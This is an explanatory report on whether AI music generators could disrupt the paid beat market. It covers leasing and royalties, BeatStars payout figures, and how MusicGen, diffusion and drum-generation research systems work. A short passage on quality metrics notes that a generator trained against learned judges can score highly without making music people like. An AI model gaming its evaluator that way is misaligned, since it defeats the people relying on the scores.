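# AI-Generated Beats and the Music Business

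## What a beat is, how it is paid for and what disruption would mean

A beat is the instrumental track, usually drums, bass and a melodic figure, over which someone raps or sings. Hip-hop and much of pop and R&B depend on beats. Artists used to have to make their own beats, hire a producer or buy from one. Music generators, which are models or services that produce music audio from text, lyrics or other audio, now offer another way. The best-known services, Suno and Udio, turn a short written prompt into a complete song with vocals and instruments. Whether music generators could disrupt the music business depends a good deal on who pays for beats now and what exactly they buy.

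The U.S. Copyright Office's *Sampling, Interpolations, Beat Stores and More* uses Lil Nas X's 2019 hit "Old Town Road" as an example throughout. The producer YoungKio built a beat from the banjo and other instruments on the Nine Inch Nails recording "34 Ghosts IV" and put it up for sale in an online beat store. Lil Nas X licensed the beat for $30 and added lyrics.

A sample is a piece of recorded sound reused in a new recording, like the one YoungKio took from Nine Inch Nails. Samples can come from a release, as that one did, or from a library that sells them. Many library samples are loops, which are short recorded phrases made to be repeated and combined with others. A stem is one separate part of a recording, such as the drums or the voice. A producer who has the stems can mute the bass or turn down the snare without changing anything else. Accompaniment generation means using a model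 to produce a new part that fits music the user already has, such as drums for a guitar recording.

A beat file contains only some of a producer's work. Berklee Online's *Record Producer* describes someone who helps artists choose material and adapt arrangements, coaches them in the studio, hires side musicians and advises on the mix. A rapper who uses a downloaded beat still has to choose the right one, fit verses and choruses to it, record a good vocal take and balance the voice against the instruments. In hip-hop, "producer" also covers people who make beats and may never meet the vocalist. The two jobs overlap, and one person often does both, but a generator that can make beats may be no help in coaching a nervous singer.

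### Two copyrights in one song

A song usually carries two copyrights. One covers the composition, which is the written music and words (US law calls it the "musical work"), and the other covers the recording, which is the fixed sound. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What Musicians Should Know about Copyright* says that different people commonly own the two and license them separately. The textbook chapter *The Music Royalty System Today* uses the Eagles' "Take It Easy" as an example. Jackson Browne and Glenn Frey wrote the song and share half of the composition copyright, their publisher Warner/Chappell owns the other half, and the band's record company, Asylum, owns the recording. Each stream produces one royalty for the composition and another for the recording.

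Anyone who samples a record uses both the composition and the recording, and may need permission from both owners. Someone who replays the same tune with new instruments uses only the composition, because the US right in a recording does not cover independent sound-alikes, however close. The U.S. Copyright Office says that nobody can own scales, chords or arpeggios, and that copyright does not protect short musical phrases. A plain drum pattern may therefore have little protection as a composition, and most of its legal value may be in the particular recording.

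### How producers get paid

Apart from free beats, the cheapest legal option is usually a lease, a non-exclusive licence that the producer can sell to many buyers. Leases tend to come with limits, such as a cap on streams or sales, a ban on use in music videos, or an expiry date. Even those called "premium" or "unlimited" may have limits. The success of "Old Town Road" soon exceeded the terms of its $30 licence, and Lil Nas X had to renegotiate with YoungKio. Leasing appeals to producers because of the volume of sales. In Music Business Worldwide's *BeatStars has paid creators over $400m to date*, Abe Batshon, chief executive of the beat marketplace BeatStars, says the producer earns from one beat several times, while the artist keeps all the royalties on the recording and shares the publishing, which is the income from the composition.

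An exclusive licence stops the producer from licensing the beat to anyone else. It costs more and usually carries fewer restrictions, but it can expire. The producer may keep a percentage of the new song's royalties.

Producers who work for major-label artists are paid a fee for each track. According to a 2023 *Billboard* article that Radio X republished, the fee usually starts at around $15,000, and $30,000 to $40,000 is a good range for an established producer. The producer gets half at the start and half after delivering a recording that the label accepts. The second half is an advance, so the producer's royalties go towards repaying it before the producer receives any more money.

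Producers count those royalties in "points". Two points means two per cent of the same base used to calculate the artist's royalty, according to the Arts Law Centre of Australia's *Producer Agreement Factsheet* (2024). Two to five points is common, and they come out of the artist's share. Suppose a producer gets four points and $30,000, of which $15,000 is an advance. The royalties cover the advance only when the base reaches $375,000, or later if the contract lets the label recover its recording costs first. Many tracks never earn back the advance, so the producer receives nothing from the recording beyond the fee.

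Streaming has changed how producers are paid. Collins (2026), an entertainment lawyer, restates the old three to five points as 15 to 25 per cent of net receipts for many producers, and more for established ones. Independent artists pay much smaller fees. Ari's Take's *How Do Producer and Songwriter Splits Work* gives $1,500 plus 20 per cent of net royalties as a typical arrangement. Producer deals have no standard contract, according to CMU's *Music Producers Guild launches new guide on producer deals* (2026).

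Beat makers can also earn as songwriters. In hip-hop, the parties sometimes assign half of the composition to the words and vocal melody and half to the track underneath. An artist who replaced the beat maker with a generator might keep that second half and save the fee.

Loops sell in smaller units than beats, very often to other producers. Subscribers to Splice, a large loop library, receive monthly credits and spend one on each sample. The company uses the credits to track which sounds people download, and it promises attribution and payment to every sound's creator.

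Music for video is a separate trade. A film-maker or advertiser needs a synchronisation licence for the composition and a master use licence for the recording. The U.S. Copyright Office's *How Songwriters, Composers, and Performers Get Paid* notes that the law provides no compulsory licence for either, so the owners can refuse or set their own price. Production music, made to be licensed as background for video, advertising and broadcasting, is easier to license when one library controls both rights and can grant them in a single purchase.

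Software was making music for this market well before Suno. Jukedeck, a London start-up, generated royalty-free music for online videos. It sold some of its intellectual property to TikTok's owner ByteDance, which also hired several of its staff, and its website was offline by July 2019, Gadgets 360 reported. Amper Music, which assembled customised tracks from more than a million recorded samples, sold certain assets to the stock-image company Shutterstock (2020), and its employees moved there too.

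### The royalty pool

Once a song is out, streaming services pay for it from a royalty pool: the revenue a service divides among rightsholders, usually by share of streams. Spotify allocates roughly two-thirds of its music revenue to royalties, about four-fifths of that for recordings and one-fifth for compositions. Apple Music and Amazon Music also divide by share of streams, according to ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music*. The formula is short:

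payment = pool × own streams ÷ all streams

If the recording pool for a month is $1 million and there are 100 million streams, a track with one million streams earns its rightsholder $10,000. At Spotify's split between recordings and compositions, the composition would earn about another $2,500, so a beat maker with a half share of it would get about $1,250 before fees. Under an ordinary lease, that is all the beat maker gets from the streams.

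If AI-generated tracks add ten million streams while subscription and advertising revenue stays the same, the same track, with the same million listens, earns $9,091. A track's share falls whenever other tracks gain streams and it does not (The Pudding, 2022). If the AI streams replace human ones, total streams stay at 100 million and human recordings as a group lose a tenth of the pool, with the loss falling on the tracks people stopped playing. If AI music brought in new subscribers, the larger pool would offset some of these losses.

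The number of uploads is not part of the formula, though the argument often starts from it. In Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026), the entertainment lawyer Krystle Delgado, who is co-leading a class action against Suno and Udio, points to the tens of thousands of AI tracks arriving on streaming services and concludes that "simple math" will let them drown out human music. Delgado is right that all the music draws on one pool, but a track that nobody plays takes nothing from it. Since April 2024 Spotify has also excluded tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months from the recording pool. Mass uploads can still clutter search results and recommendations, or give fraudsters more tracks on which to run up fake plays. But calculating how much money has moved requires the AI tracks' share of paid streams.

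The standard source for the size of the whole market is IFPI, the record companies' international trade body. Its *Global Music Report 2026* (2026) puts global recorded-music revenue at $31.7 billion in 2025, up 6.4 per cent, with paid streaming subscriptions accounting for 52.4 per cent. One per cent of that market is $317 million, and the year's growth was about $1.9 billion. Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI’s Global Music Report 2026* stresses that these are wholesale figures, which count the money that reaches labels, distributors and artists. What a rapper pays for a lease, or a producer for a loop subscription, is a cost of making records and falls outside the total, so beat sales could collapse without changing it.

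### Three claims and five conditions

"Disruption" runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The mildest form of disruption is that AI makes production cheaper. A producer who generates a melody, keeps four bars and builds the rest by hand is making AI-assisted music, meaning human-led music that uses AI for some part. Batshon told Music Business Worldwide that Lemonaide, an AI tool that partners with BeatStars, had helped hundreds of thousands of creators generate ideas faster. Batshon has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is modest. All of those creators could still sell beats as before, perhaps against more competition.

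A stronger claim is replacement, meaning that AI output takes the place of beats and loops that people now pay for. Beat makers and loop libraries would lose sales. The artists who used to buy from them may do rather well, since they would still release songs and collect streaming royalties, but would share those royalties with fewer people.

Another claim is that AI music takes listening time, and with it revenue, from human recordings. This mainly concerns fully AI-generated music, in which all the audio comes from a generator. The losers would include singers and bands who have never bought a beat. Planet Money states flatly that AI music is already taking income from human musicians, but it infers this from how the shared revenue pool works and gives no measured loss.

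Making production cheaper requires little more than a working tool. But five conditions must hold for AI to replace paid beats or take listeners away from human-made music on a commercial scale.

1. **Usable and controllable output.** An artist needs a beat at a certain tempo and in a key that suits the voice, with room for a chorus, and often wants the stems. An impressive clip that nobody can edit may be worth less than a cheap lease.
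2. **The right to train.** Generators learn from existing music, and Suno and Udio argue that US fair use, a doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying, covers what they did. That question was still before the courts in August 2026. The alternative is a licensed model, a generator trained on recordings whose owners agreed to it, and then the owners want paying. So do the people who made the records: the songwriter Tiffany Red told Planet Money that good songwriters do not fear for their jobs, and asked what share of the labels' settlements would reach them.
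3. **A right the seller can pass on.** Anyone who buys a beat for release is buying permission to use it. YoungKio could license the new beat but could not give away Nine Inch Nails' rights in the sample, so Lil Nas X needed a licence from the band as well. With a generated beat, the buyer has to ask whether anyone owns it at all, and whether it reproduces something that belongs to somebody else.
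4. **A buyer who would otherwise have paid a human.** A parent who generates a birthday song has probably not cost any producer a sale. Nor does a rapper who used to take free beats. In streaming the equivalent is an hour of listening that would otherwise have gone to a human recording.
5. **Access to distribution.** A generated song earns from the pool only if a distributor delivers it and the service accepts it and counts its plays. Spotify leaves the use of AI to artists, but it is introducing a filter against mass uploads and duplicates, and it plans to show AI credits where labels and distributors supply them. Some generators are walled gardens, services whose generated music users cannot download or distribute elsewhere. Songs made there cannot draw on Spotify's pool, although the time people spend playing with them may still come out of the time they spend on Spotify.

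## MusicGen and DARC: how a model generates a drum part

Whether an artist can use a generated beat depends largely on how much of it the artist can control, which depends on how the generator works. Suppose a rapper types "slow hip-hop beat, dusty drums, 90 beats per minute" and asks for 30 seconds. MusicGen, which Copet, Kreuk and colleagues at Meta introduced in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023), is a convenient system for showing how a generator handles this request. It is an older model whose standard version makes mono audio in 30-second stretches, while current generators make several minutes of stereo. But Meta released the code and the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and a good deal of open research on drum generation still builds on them.

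### Turning sound into tokens

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. MusicGen's audio has 32,000 numbers for each second of sound, so the rapper's 30 seconds come to 960,000. Predicting them one after another would be very slow.

A neural codec shortens the list. Its encoder compresses sound and its decoder rebuilds it, and the two are trained together to reproduce real recordings. MusicGen's codec, EnCodec, cuts the wave into frames of 640 numbers, which gives 32,000 ÷ 640 = 50 frames a second. The encoder summarises each frame as a short list of values and then replaces that list with four tokens. Each token is the number of an entry in its own codebook, a fixed table of 2,048 entries.

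The codebooks are used in order, and each one after the first approximates the error left by the one before it. If a frame held a single value, 7.3, and the closest entry in the first codebook were 5, the error would be 2.3. The closest entry in the second might be 2, leaving 0.3 for the remaining two codebooks. The sum of the chosen entries is close to the original value. The first token is therefore a rough approximation of the frame, and the other three are increasingly fine corrections.

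Each second of audio takes 50 frames of four tokens each, or 200 tokens, and the whole clip takes 6,000. At 90 beats per minute, a beat lasts two-thirds of a second, which is about 33 frames or 133 tokens. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) puts the data rate at 2,200 bits a second. Uncompressed 16-bit audio at the same sampling rate would need 512,000 bits a second.

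The decoder turns the tokens back into sound by looking up their entries and rebuilding the wave. Each frame's tokens describe everything that sounds during that fiftieth of a second, and no token stands for a single instrument such as the snare or bass. MusicGen's output is therefore a finished mix, so the rapper cannot simply mute the bass.

### Predicting the tokens

MusicGen generates music with a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots. The transformer takes the text prompt and the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. MusicGen then draws at random from the 250 most likely, so the same prompt gives a different beat each time. To strengthen the effect of the prompt, it computes each prediction with and without the text and exaggerates the difference.

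Copet and colleagues trained MusicGen's transformer on 20,000 hours of licensed music. About 390,000 of the 400,000 tracks were instrumental stock music from Shutterstock and Pond5.

Predicting 6,000 tokens one at a time takes 6,000 passes through the network. Predicting all four tokens of a frame at once would cut this to 1,500, but a correction depends on the token it corrects, and the model would have to guess both together. MusicGen's solution is a delay pattern, which starts each codebook one step after the one before:

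| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough token | frame 1 | frame 2 | frame 3 | frame 4 | frame 5 |
| Correction 1 | – | frame 1 | frame 2 | frame 3 | frame 4 |
| Correction 2 | – | – | frame 1 | frame 2 | frame 3 |
| Correction 3 | – | – | – | frame 1 | frame 2 |

From the fourth step on, each step produces four tokens, each for a different frame. By the time the model predicts a correction for frame 1, it already has that frame's rough token. The clip takes 1,500 steps, plus three at the end to finish the delayed corrections.

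The shortcut barely reduces quality. On a scale of 1 to 100, human raters gave the delay pattern 79.7 for overall quality, the same as the full 6,000-step version. They gave 72.2 to the version that predicts each frame's four tokens together.

### Diffusion, and models that plan first

The other main way to generate music uses continuous values instead of tokens. An encoder compresses the recording into lists of these values, called latents, and the generator learns to turn random noise into latents that decode to music.

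In diffusion, the training program adds noise to the latents of a real recording, and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new clip, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Flow matching is a close relative, and its most common form is easy to write down:

mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × music

Here t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all music). The network learns to predict the direction from noise to music, which is music − noise. If one latent value starts at −1 as noise and should end at 3, the direction is +4, and the mixture is 0 a quarter of the way along. A perfect prediction would take the system to the end in one step. In practice, many different pieces of music could produce the same noisy mixture, so the network has to predict again as the noise decreases.

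MusicGen generates a clip in steps from beginning to end, whereas each step of diffusion or flow matching revises the whole clip. With those two methods, a longer clip doesn't have to take more steps, although each step takes more computation. *Stemphonic* (2026), a diffusion system that generates several stems at once, uses 12 latent frames per second, each holding 64 continuous values. The rapper's clip takes 360 of these frames, compared with 1,500 frames in MusicGen.

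Neither method is clearly better. Modrzejewski and colleagues found only one study that compared the two on the same data and architecture, and it reported trade-offs in quality, speed and control.

In several newer systems, a language model first writes a plan, such as a melody, a score or a sequence of tokens that sketches the structure, and a diffusion or flow model then renders it as sound. The language model can handle the order of verse and chorus without producing every detail of a cymbal. YuE2, an open song model from September 2026, writes a score that the user can edit before the renderer turns it into 48 kHz stereo, which is much more useful than a prompt for someone who wants to move one note. However, the renderer trains on clean plans taken from real music, so the result can be worse when it works from the language model's imperfect ones.

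### DARC: drums from a mix and a beatboxed rhythm

A producer who already has a guitar and a bass line needs drums that fit them, a task called accompaniment generation. STAGE, a drum model from 2025, adapts the smallest version of MusicGen to this task. It takes the tokens of the mix without drums, followed by a marker, and continues the sequence with drum tokens. STAGE can also take a click track as a guide to tempo, but a click track cannot specify where the kick and snare should fall.

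Brosnan (2026) tried to add that control in *DARC*, a final project for a course at Carnegie Mellon University. DARC takes the song's other stems and a recording of a rhythm that the user has tapped or beatboxed. It is meant to use the stems to determine what kind of drum kit suits the song, and the user's rhythm to determine the pattern.

The difficulty is to keep the rhythm of the beatboxing and lose the sound of the mouth. DARC uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits a spectrogram S (a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment) into two parts:

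S ≈ W × H

W describes what each type of sound is like, and H records when each type occurs. DARC discards W, then sorts the types by total energy so that the first three roughly correspond to kick, snare and hi-hat. The drum model receives a list of times and types, but not the sound of the voice.

Brosnan froze about 80 per cent of STAGE's weights and trained the rest for two hours on a single graphics processor. The training audio, about six hours by Brosnan's estimate, came from the Free Music Archive, a collection of freely available recordings. It had no separate drum stems, so Brosnan extracted them with the separation program Demucs.

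Brosnan compared DARC with STAGE and TRIA. TRIA, which O'Reilly, Barnett and colleagues presented in *The Rhythm In Anything* (2025), also turns tapping or beatboxing into drums, but it takes the sound of the kit from an example recording and ignores the rest of the song. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of generated hits that match the requested rhythm with the share of requested hits that appear. A perfect score is 1. COCOLA, an automatic score, measured how well the drum stem fit the rest of the song.

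| | All hits (F1) | Kick (F1) | Snare (F1) | Fit with the mix (COCOLA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAGE | 0.270 | 0.056 | 0.134 | 63.98 |
| TRIA | 0.347 | 0.180 | 0.382 | – |
| DARC | 0.188 | 0.053 | 0.111 | 53.59 |
| Real drums | – | – | – | 63.72 |

DARC came last on every measure. It did worse than STAGE, the model it started from, even though STAGE had received only a click track made from the same beatboxing. So the experiment gives no evidence that the extra rhythm input helped.

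Brosnan says the scores were probably low because the poor audio caused errors in the programs that detect drum hits. The audio had frequent artefacts, and other instruments were audible behind the drums, probably because Demucs had left traces of them in the training stems. Brosnan expects the scores to rise considerably with cleaner sound, which is plausible but untested.

The scores are also unreliable. O'Reilly and colleagues had already tested TRIA on beatboxing from the same dataset and got an F1 of 0.52 for the kick. Brosnan got 0.18 with the same timing tolerance, but used longer recordings and filtered and compressed all the audio before scoring it. If the test procedure can cut a model's score by two-thirds, small differences in the table mean little.

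STAGE's drums also scored slightly higher on COCOLA than the real ones. Brosnan noticed that STAGE's parts had many more notes than the original drummers' and suspects that every extra note that was in time raised the score, even where a listener would find the part too busy.

### Why quality scores disagree with listeners

Researchers have relied mostly on the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) to measure the quality of generated music. An audio-recognition network turns each clip into a list of values, and FAD compares the values for a set of generated clips with those for a set of real ones. If there were only one value per clip, the formula would be:

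FAD = (difference between the averages)² + (difference between the spreads)²

The full version does the same with many values at once. A lower number means that the two sets are more alike.

FAD therefore scores a collection of clips as a whole, so shuffling them so that every user received somebody else's beat would not change the score. The score also depends on which real recordings serve as the reference and on the recognition network, which may have learned to tell a dog from a car but have little sensitivity to a late snare. With few clips, the estimate tends to be too high. Modrzejewski and colleagues conclude that FAD correlates only weakly with people's preferences in music.

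MusicGen's own results show that a better FAD doesn't always mean a better rating from listeners. Its largest version got the best rating, 84.8, with an FAD of 3.8. The smallest version had a better FAD, 3.1, but a rating of only 78.4. Riffusion, an earlier generator, was rated slightly higher than that, at 79.3, despite a much worse FAD of 14.8. Copet and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the reference set contains noisy recordings, which would make cleaner output less similar to the reference.

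Newer automatic judges learn from human ratings, which helps, but they also learn shortcuts. Some judges trained on one set of song ratings learned to treat genre as a sign of quality and overrate pop. Developers also use such judges to train generators, and a generator can learn to get high scores without making music that people like.

Listening tests avoid these problems but measure less than people tend to assume. Online raters scored clips for 40 instrumental prompts, and MusicGen beat Google's MusicLM 84.8 to 80.5. The published comparison includes no ratings of human recordings, so it only ranks generators against one another.

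The test of TRIA is more recent and closer to what a beat maker needs. O'Reilly and colleagues played 116 listeners a tapped or beatboxed rhythm and then two drum clips, and asked which was the more pleasing version that kept the original groove. They mainly compared TRIA with MelodyFlow, a general music-editing model about 25 times its size. Listeners had no statistically significant preference between the two, though TRIA followed the beatboxing much more closely. Its F1 was 0.52 for the kick and 0.32 for the snare, compared with 0.21 and 0.19 for MelodyFlow.

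Listeners may not mind a loose interpretation, or clips of three to four seconds may be too short for the difference to matter. Both models easily beat a random excerpt of human drumming, but that excerpt was unrelated to the requested rhythm. Listeners did not compare the models with a drummer playing the same part. The test shows that the models can follow a rhythm well enough for people to notice, but not whether a producer would pay for the result.

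TRIA was trained on eight hours of drum recordings, compared with 20,000 hours of music for MelodyFlow, and training took about 27 hours on four graphics processors. The licence on those drum recordings covers only educational use, so a commercial version would need other data, but a company could plausibly record or license eight hours of drumming. Obtaining the rights to training data may therefore be a much smaller obstacle for a model that makes only drums than for a generator of complete songs.

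### Can MusicGen tap along?

Timing is easier to measure than quality. In *Can Music Generation Models Tap Along?*, Fang, Wang and Fujinaga (2026) tested whether MusicGen could produce percussion in time with an existing song. Researchers call the underlying task beat tracking, where "beat" means the pulse a listener taps to.

The system uses a large MusicGen model to process the song and a small one to generate the percussion. Both stay frozen, and only an adapter between them is trained, using 49 hours of music with marked pulses. A small separate program then reads the pulse positions from the generated percussion.

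The small MusicGen tended to continue its own rhythm regardless of the song. To counter this, the researchers usually replaced the earlier percussion with silence during training. Without this step, accuracy on their validation songs dropped to 0.31.

The system reached an F-measure (the same kind of score as F1) of about 0.85 on GTZAN, a collection of 999 songs it had not trained on. A pulse counted as correct if it fell within 70 milliseconds of the true one. Beat This!, the best conventional tracker in the comparison, did somewhat better. The system's errors were mostly pulses at half or double speed, or halfway between the correct ones, and it seldom lost track of the beat entirely.

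When the researchers then removed the drums from the songs, their system lost less accuracy than any other in the comparison. It had the advantage of being trained on music without drums, but a version without that training also lost less accuracy than the conventional trackers. In one disco song, removing the drums left the loudest sounds halfway between the pulses. The conventional trackers marked those sounds as the pulse for almost the whole excerpt, while the MusicGen system stayed on the correct pulse.

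This is good evidence that the system can infer a pulse from the other instruments and does more than follow loud sounds. The small program that analyzes the percussion cannot explain the result, because it scored only 0.37 when it worked directly on the songs. It is less clear how much MusicGen's original training contributed. Replacing the large MusicGen with an untrained encoder, which then learned the task from scratch, reduced the GTZAN score by only 0.064, so the system evidently learned a great deal from the marked pulses.

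The version with the most realistic drum patterns had the lowest automatic score for production quality. Fang and colleagues thought STAGE and a diffusion model sounded more like real performances, but both models often drifted off the pulse or added arbitrary fills. The researchers ran no formal listening test. For now, a producer choosing among these systems would have to trade good timing against good sound.

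### What producers need and what they get

*MusGU+* (Ibáñez-Martínez, Serra and colleagues, 2026) scored ten music systems on 15 criteria that matter to musicians. DDSP-VST, Neutone Morpho, RAVE and AFTER did best on control and on fitting into a studio workflow. These four are closer to instruments than to beat makers, and the musician still supplies much of the performance. Suno and Udio came last on control. The systems that generate most of the music tended to give the musician the least control over it. The scores are based on documentation and interfaces, without a user study, and Suno has since added more editing and stem tools.

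Tempo is easier to control than key. *Stemphonic* accepts a tempo in beats per minute, and other models, such as STAGE, accept a click track. Some models also accept a key or a chord sequence. Success rates for key can be misleading. If half of a model's output is in C major by default, a request for C major will succeed half the time even if the request has no effect.

Generating separate stems was a serious weakness of the original MusicGen, but researchers have made clear progress on it. *MusicGen-Stem* (2025) generates drums, bass and the remaining instruments as separate parts, and it can replace one part while keeping the others. *Stemphonic* produces stereo stems at CD sampling rate. The main shortage is training data, since most released music is available only as a finished mix. Using separation software to get around this can result in noisy drums, as it did with DARC.

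Many models can regenerate a chosen stretch of audio without changing the rest, which would let the rapper replace a weak fill in bar eight. It is harder to change one quality throughout, such as the drum sound, while keeping the pattern. Some editing methods work backwards from the recording to noise that could have produced it, then generate from that noise with a new prompt, but errors build up along the way. Developers mostly test their editing methods on their own targets, so there is no reliable ranking.

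Speed is no longer much of an obstacle for studio work. Diff-A-Riff, an accompaniment model, can generate 95 seconds of audio in eight seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Live performance requires the model to respond while the music is playing. Magenta RealTime, Google's open model for live use, generates audio in two-second chunks, so a new instruction may have to wait that long for the next chunk. LiveBand, a 2026 system that accompanies a musician, predicts about 93 milliseconds ahead to make up for delay. Because it does this before hearing what the musician plays next, its accompaniment can still fail to match a sudden change.

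## BeatStars: the online market for beats

Many people who buy beats online need far less control than a studio producer does. They listen to finished beats until they find one that suits them, pay for a licence and record over the unchanged file. BeatStars, which Abe Batshon founded in 2008, advertises itself as the world's largest marketplace for beats. Batshon told Music Business Worldwide that buying a beat in the mid-1990s meant sending off the money and waiting days or weeks for a CD of studio files. A purchase on BeatStars takes minutes, so an AI generator has little advantage in speed. But if AI replaces paid beats anywhere, it should start here, because the beats are cheap and the buyer may never speak to the producer.

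### How a lease works

The producer uploads a beat, lists its genre, tempo and key, and sets a price for each type of licence. Shoppers hear a demo with a watermark, typically a spoken tag, so that they can't simply record the preview. *How to make music with AI* (2025), a guide from the rival hip-hop marketplace Traktrain, puts typical prices for a beginner's beat at $30 for an MP3, $50 for a WAV and about $100 for exclusive rights. An MP3 is compressed, while a WAV keeps the full sound quality. Some buyers also want the stems, which make an offer more valuable.

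After paying, the artist gets the files and a licence that limits what they can do with the song, for example by capping it at 100,000 streams. If the song passes the cap, the artist has to buy a bigger licence or negotiate one, and the producer gets paid again. The cap lets a producer charge an unknown rapper $30 and still earn more if the song becomes a hit.

Other licences expire after a set period. BandLab, a music-making platform that has bought BeatStars' competitor Airbit, has its own beat store, where non-exclusive licences last ten years. An artist who wants to keep using the beat after that has to buy a new licence.

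A lease usually also leaves the producer with a share of the composition. Beatopia, another beat seller, splits the composition equally between producer and artist by default, according to its *Legal* page. Terms for the recording vary more. Beatopia treats the artist and producer as joint owners of the released recording, whereas Batshon says artists who lease on BeatStars keep all the recording royalties.

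The share of the composition can be worth much more than the lease. Using the earlier round numbers for Spotify, half of the composition earns $1,250 from a million streams, so it exceeds the price of a $30 lease after 24,000 streams. If a stream paid a third as much, it would take 72,000. On a successful song, keeping this share would be an artist's main saving from using a generator.

Many artists can lease the same beat, so their songs may contain the same recording. YouTube's automatic matching can then flag one artist's video as a copy of another's, even though both have paid for the lease.

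A producer can lease a beat for years and then sell an exclusive licence. At Traktrain's prices, the exclusive licence brings in about as much as three or four MP3 leases, so selling one is a good deal only when the beat attracts few or no leases.

Artists who already have leases normally keep them when the producer sells exclusive rights to the beat. Under section 205(e) of the US Copyright Act, a signed, written non-exclusive licence prevails over a later conflicting transfer, and an exclusive licence counts as a transfer. The buyer of an "exclusive" beat may therefore hear it on other people's older songs. If the earlier artists' leases expire, however, the producer can no longer sell them new ones.

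Lil Nas X leased the beat for "Old Town Road" on BeatStars for $30. The lease did not settle the terms that would apply if the song became a hit, or the rights to the beat's Nine Inch Nails sample. The song now credits Trent Reznor and Atticus Ross of Nine Inch Nails as co-writers.

A shopper listening to a banjo riff in a beat store cannot easily tell that it came from someone else's record. The legal doubts about generated beats are serious, but a cheap beat by a human producer can also carry legal risks.

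### Type beats and how buyers find them

Sellers often label their work as a "type beat", meaning an instrumental in the style of a named artist, who usually had no part in making it. A producer who titles a video "Drake type beat" hopes to reach rappers who search YouTube for that phrase because they want to sound like Drake. The video links to a store where rappers can buy a licence.

Shoppers can also search a marketplace by genre, tempo or key, or browse its charts. Batshon says record labels scout from the BeatStars charts. Sellers can pay for more attention through BeatStars' Promote service. Sanchez, in *How to Sell Beats Online*, says a seller's income depends on the size of the catalogue and the traffic the seller sends to it.

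Searching for a type beat is a lot like prompting a generator. One of Traktrain's sample prompts asks for a dark trap beat with piano and heavy bass at 150 beats per minute, and a rapper could search for the same thing on BeatStars. Type beats also follow familiar styles on purpose, and music generators have plenty of familiar music to learn from, so type beats are easier to imitate than beats people want for their originality.

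### What the company's figures imply

BeatStars had paid creators more than $400 million by late 2025, according to Berger's *BeatStars Acquires Lemonaide AI for Generative Music*. The company also reported 10 million creators, more than 11 million beats, 1.5 million downloads a month and 82 songs on the Billboard Hot 100.

Dividing $400 million by 10 million gives $40 per creator since the site launched in 2009. That average fits almost nobody, partly because the 10 million includes buyers. Music Business Worldwide's *After partnering with AI music startup Lemonaide, BeatStars unveils AI music creation* gave the same figure in August 2023 and described it as a community of creators, producers and recording artists.

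Many of the accounts may also be inactive. In June 2022 BeatStars reported 3 million active members. In a notice required by EU law, BeatStars (2024) reported an average of about 291,140 monthly users in the EU from February to August 2023, including people who only listened.

The income is almost certainly very uneven too, though the company's totals give no breakdown by seller. The average would still be $40 if one per cent of the 10 million accounts had earned $4,000 each and the rest nothing. Batshon's long-term goal is for a million creators to earn a living through the site, so presumably far fewer do now.

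Hits probably widen the gap. Members of BeatStars Publishing, the company's publishing arm, helped produce the 82 Hot 100 songs, which include Doechii's "Denial Is a River" and Lil Tecca's "Dark Thoughts". Some of that work may have come through ordinary studio connections, so the 82 songs may not all have started as leased beats. Music Business Worldwide's *Beat marketplace BeatStars has paid out $325m to creators to date* mentions the producer Dan Darmawan, who worked on two d4vd songs with more than a billion Spotify streams each. Even a small share of songs like those could earn a producer more than a beginner would make from years of leases.

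The payout totals that BeatStars has announced are the best available evidence of how the market has changed since music generators became common. Music Business Worldwide's *Music marketplace BeatStars has paid out $200m to creators to date* reports the earliest total, and its *BeatStars acquires ‘ethical’ generative music startup Lemonaide AI* reports the latest.

| Date | Total paid out since 2009 |
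|---|---|
| July 2020 | $85 million |
| July 2021 | $150 million |
| June 2022 | $200 million |
| August 2023 | over $250 million |
| June 2024 | $325 million |
| Late 2025 | over $400 million |
| January 2026 | over $450 million |

BeatStars paid out about $63 million a year between June 2022 and June 2024, and at least $79 million a year from then until January 2026. This increase is not what one would expect if AI generators were already destroying the market for beats.

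But the totals don't rule out losses among ordinary sellers. By 2023 they included publishing income, which can keep arriving for years after someone buys a beat, so lease sales could have fallen while royalties from older hits rose. More people may also be sharing the money.

A future fall in payouts wouldn't prove much on its own either. Batshon hoped BeatStars would pay out close to $100 million in 2022, but its total payouts rose by only a little over $100 million in the 25 months from July 2021 to August 2023. BeatStars therefore almost certainly missed the 2022 target, before MusicGen or its successors appeared.

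Prices are much weaker evidence. Traktrain's suggested price of $30 for an MP3 in 2025 is what Lil Nas X paid for a beat about seven years earlier. This suggests that asking prices for beginners' beats haven't collapsed, but it compares one marketplace's advice with a single sale, and inflation has made $30 worth less. Neither figure shows how many beats sell.

Most downloads on BeatStars are probably free or very cheap. The site has 1.5 million downloads a month, or 18 million a year. If each were a $30 lease, sales would be $540 million a year, more than the company has paid out in its whole history. Even if all of the recent $79 million a year came from $30 leases, they would account for only about 2.6 million downloads, or one in seven. A rapper who replaces a free or very cheap download with a generated beat costs the producer little or nothing in immediate sales.

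### Would a generator replace a $30 lease?

The case against disruption starts with the large existing supply of beats. With 11 million beats and 1.5 million downloads a month, the average beat gets one download about every seven months. Adding more was already almost free, because in August 2023 BeatStars cut its Starter plan, with unlimited uploads, to $19 a year. Free beats have long been available without ending paid leasing, which suggests that a cheaper substitute isn't enough to end it. Sellers lack attention, and a flood of generated beats would make that scarcer without necessarily making beats much cheaper.

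But a generator offers things that a free beat often doesn't. The rapper can ask for a particular mood and tempo, and can try again if the first result is wrong. A generated track costs a Suno subscriber cents, no beat maker takes half of the composition, and dozens of other rappers haven't leased the same file. A $30 lease buys a finished sound and limited permission to use it, often with no contact between artist and producer. An artist who only wants a serviceable track in a familiar style seems to have little reason to keep paying $30 for that.

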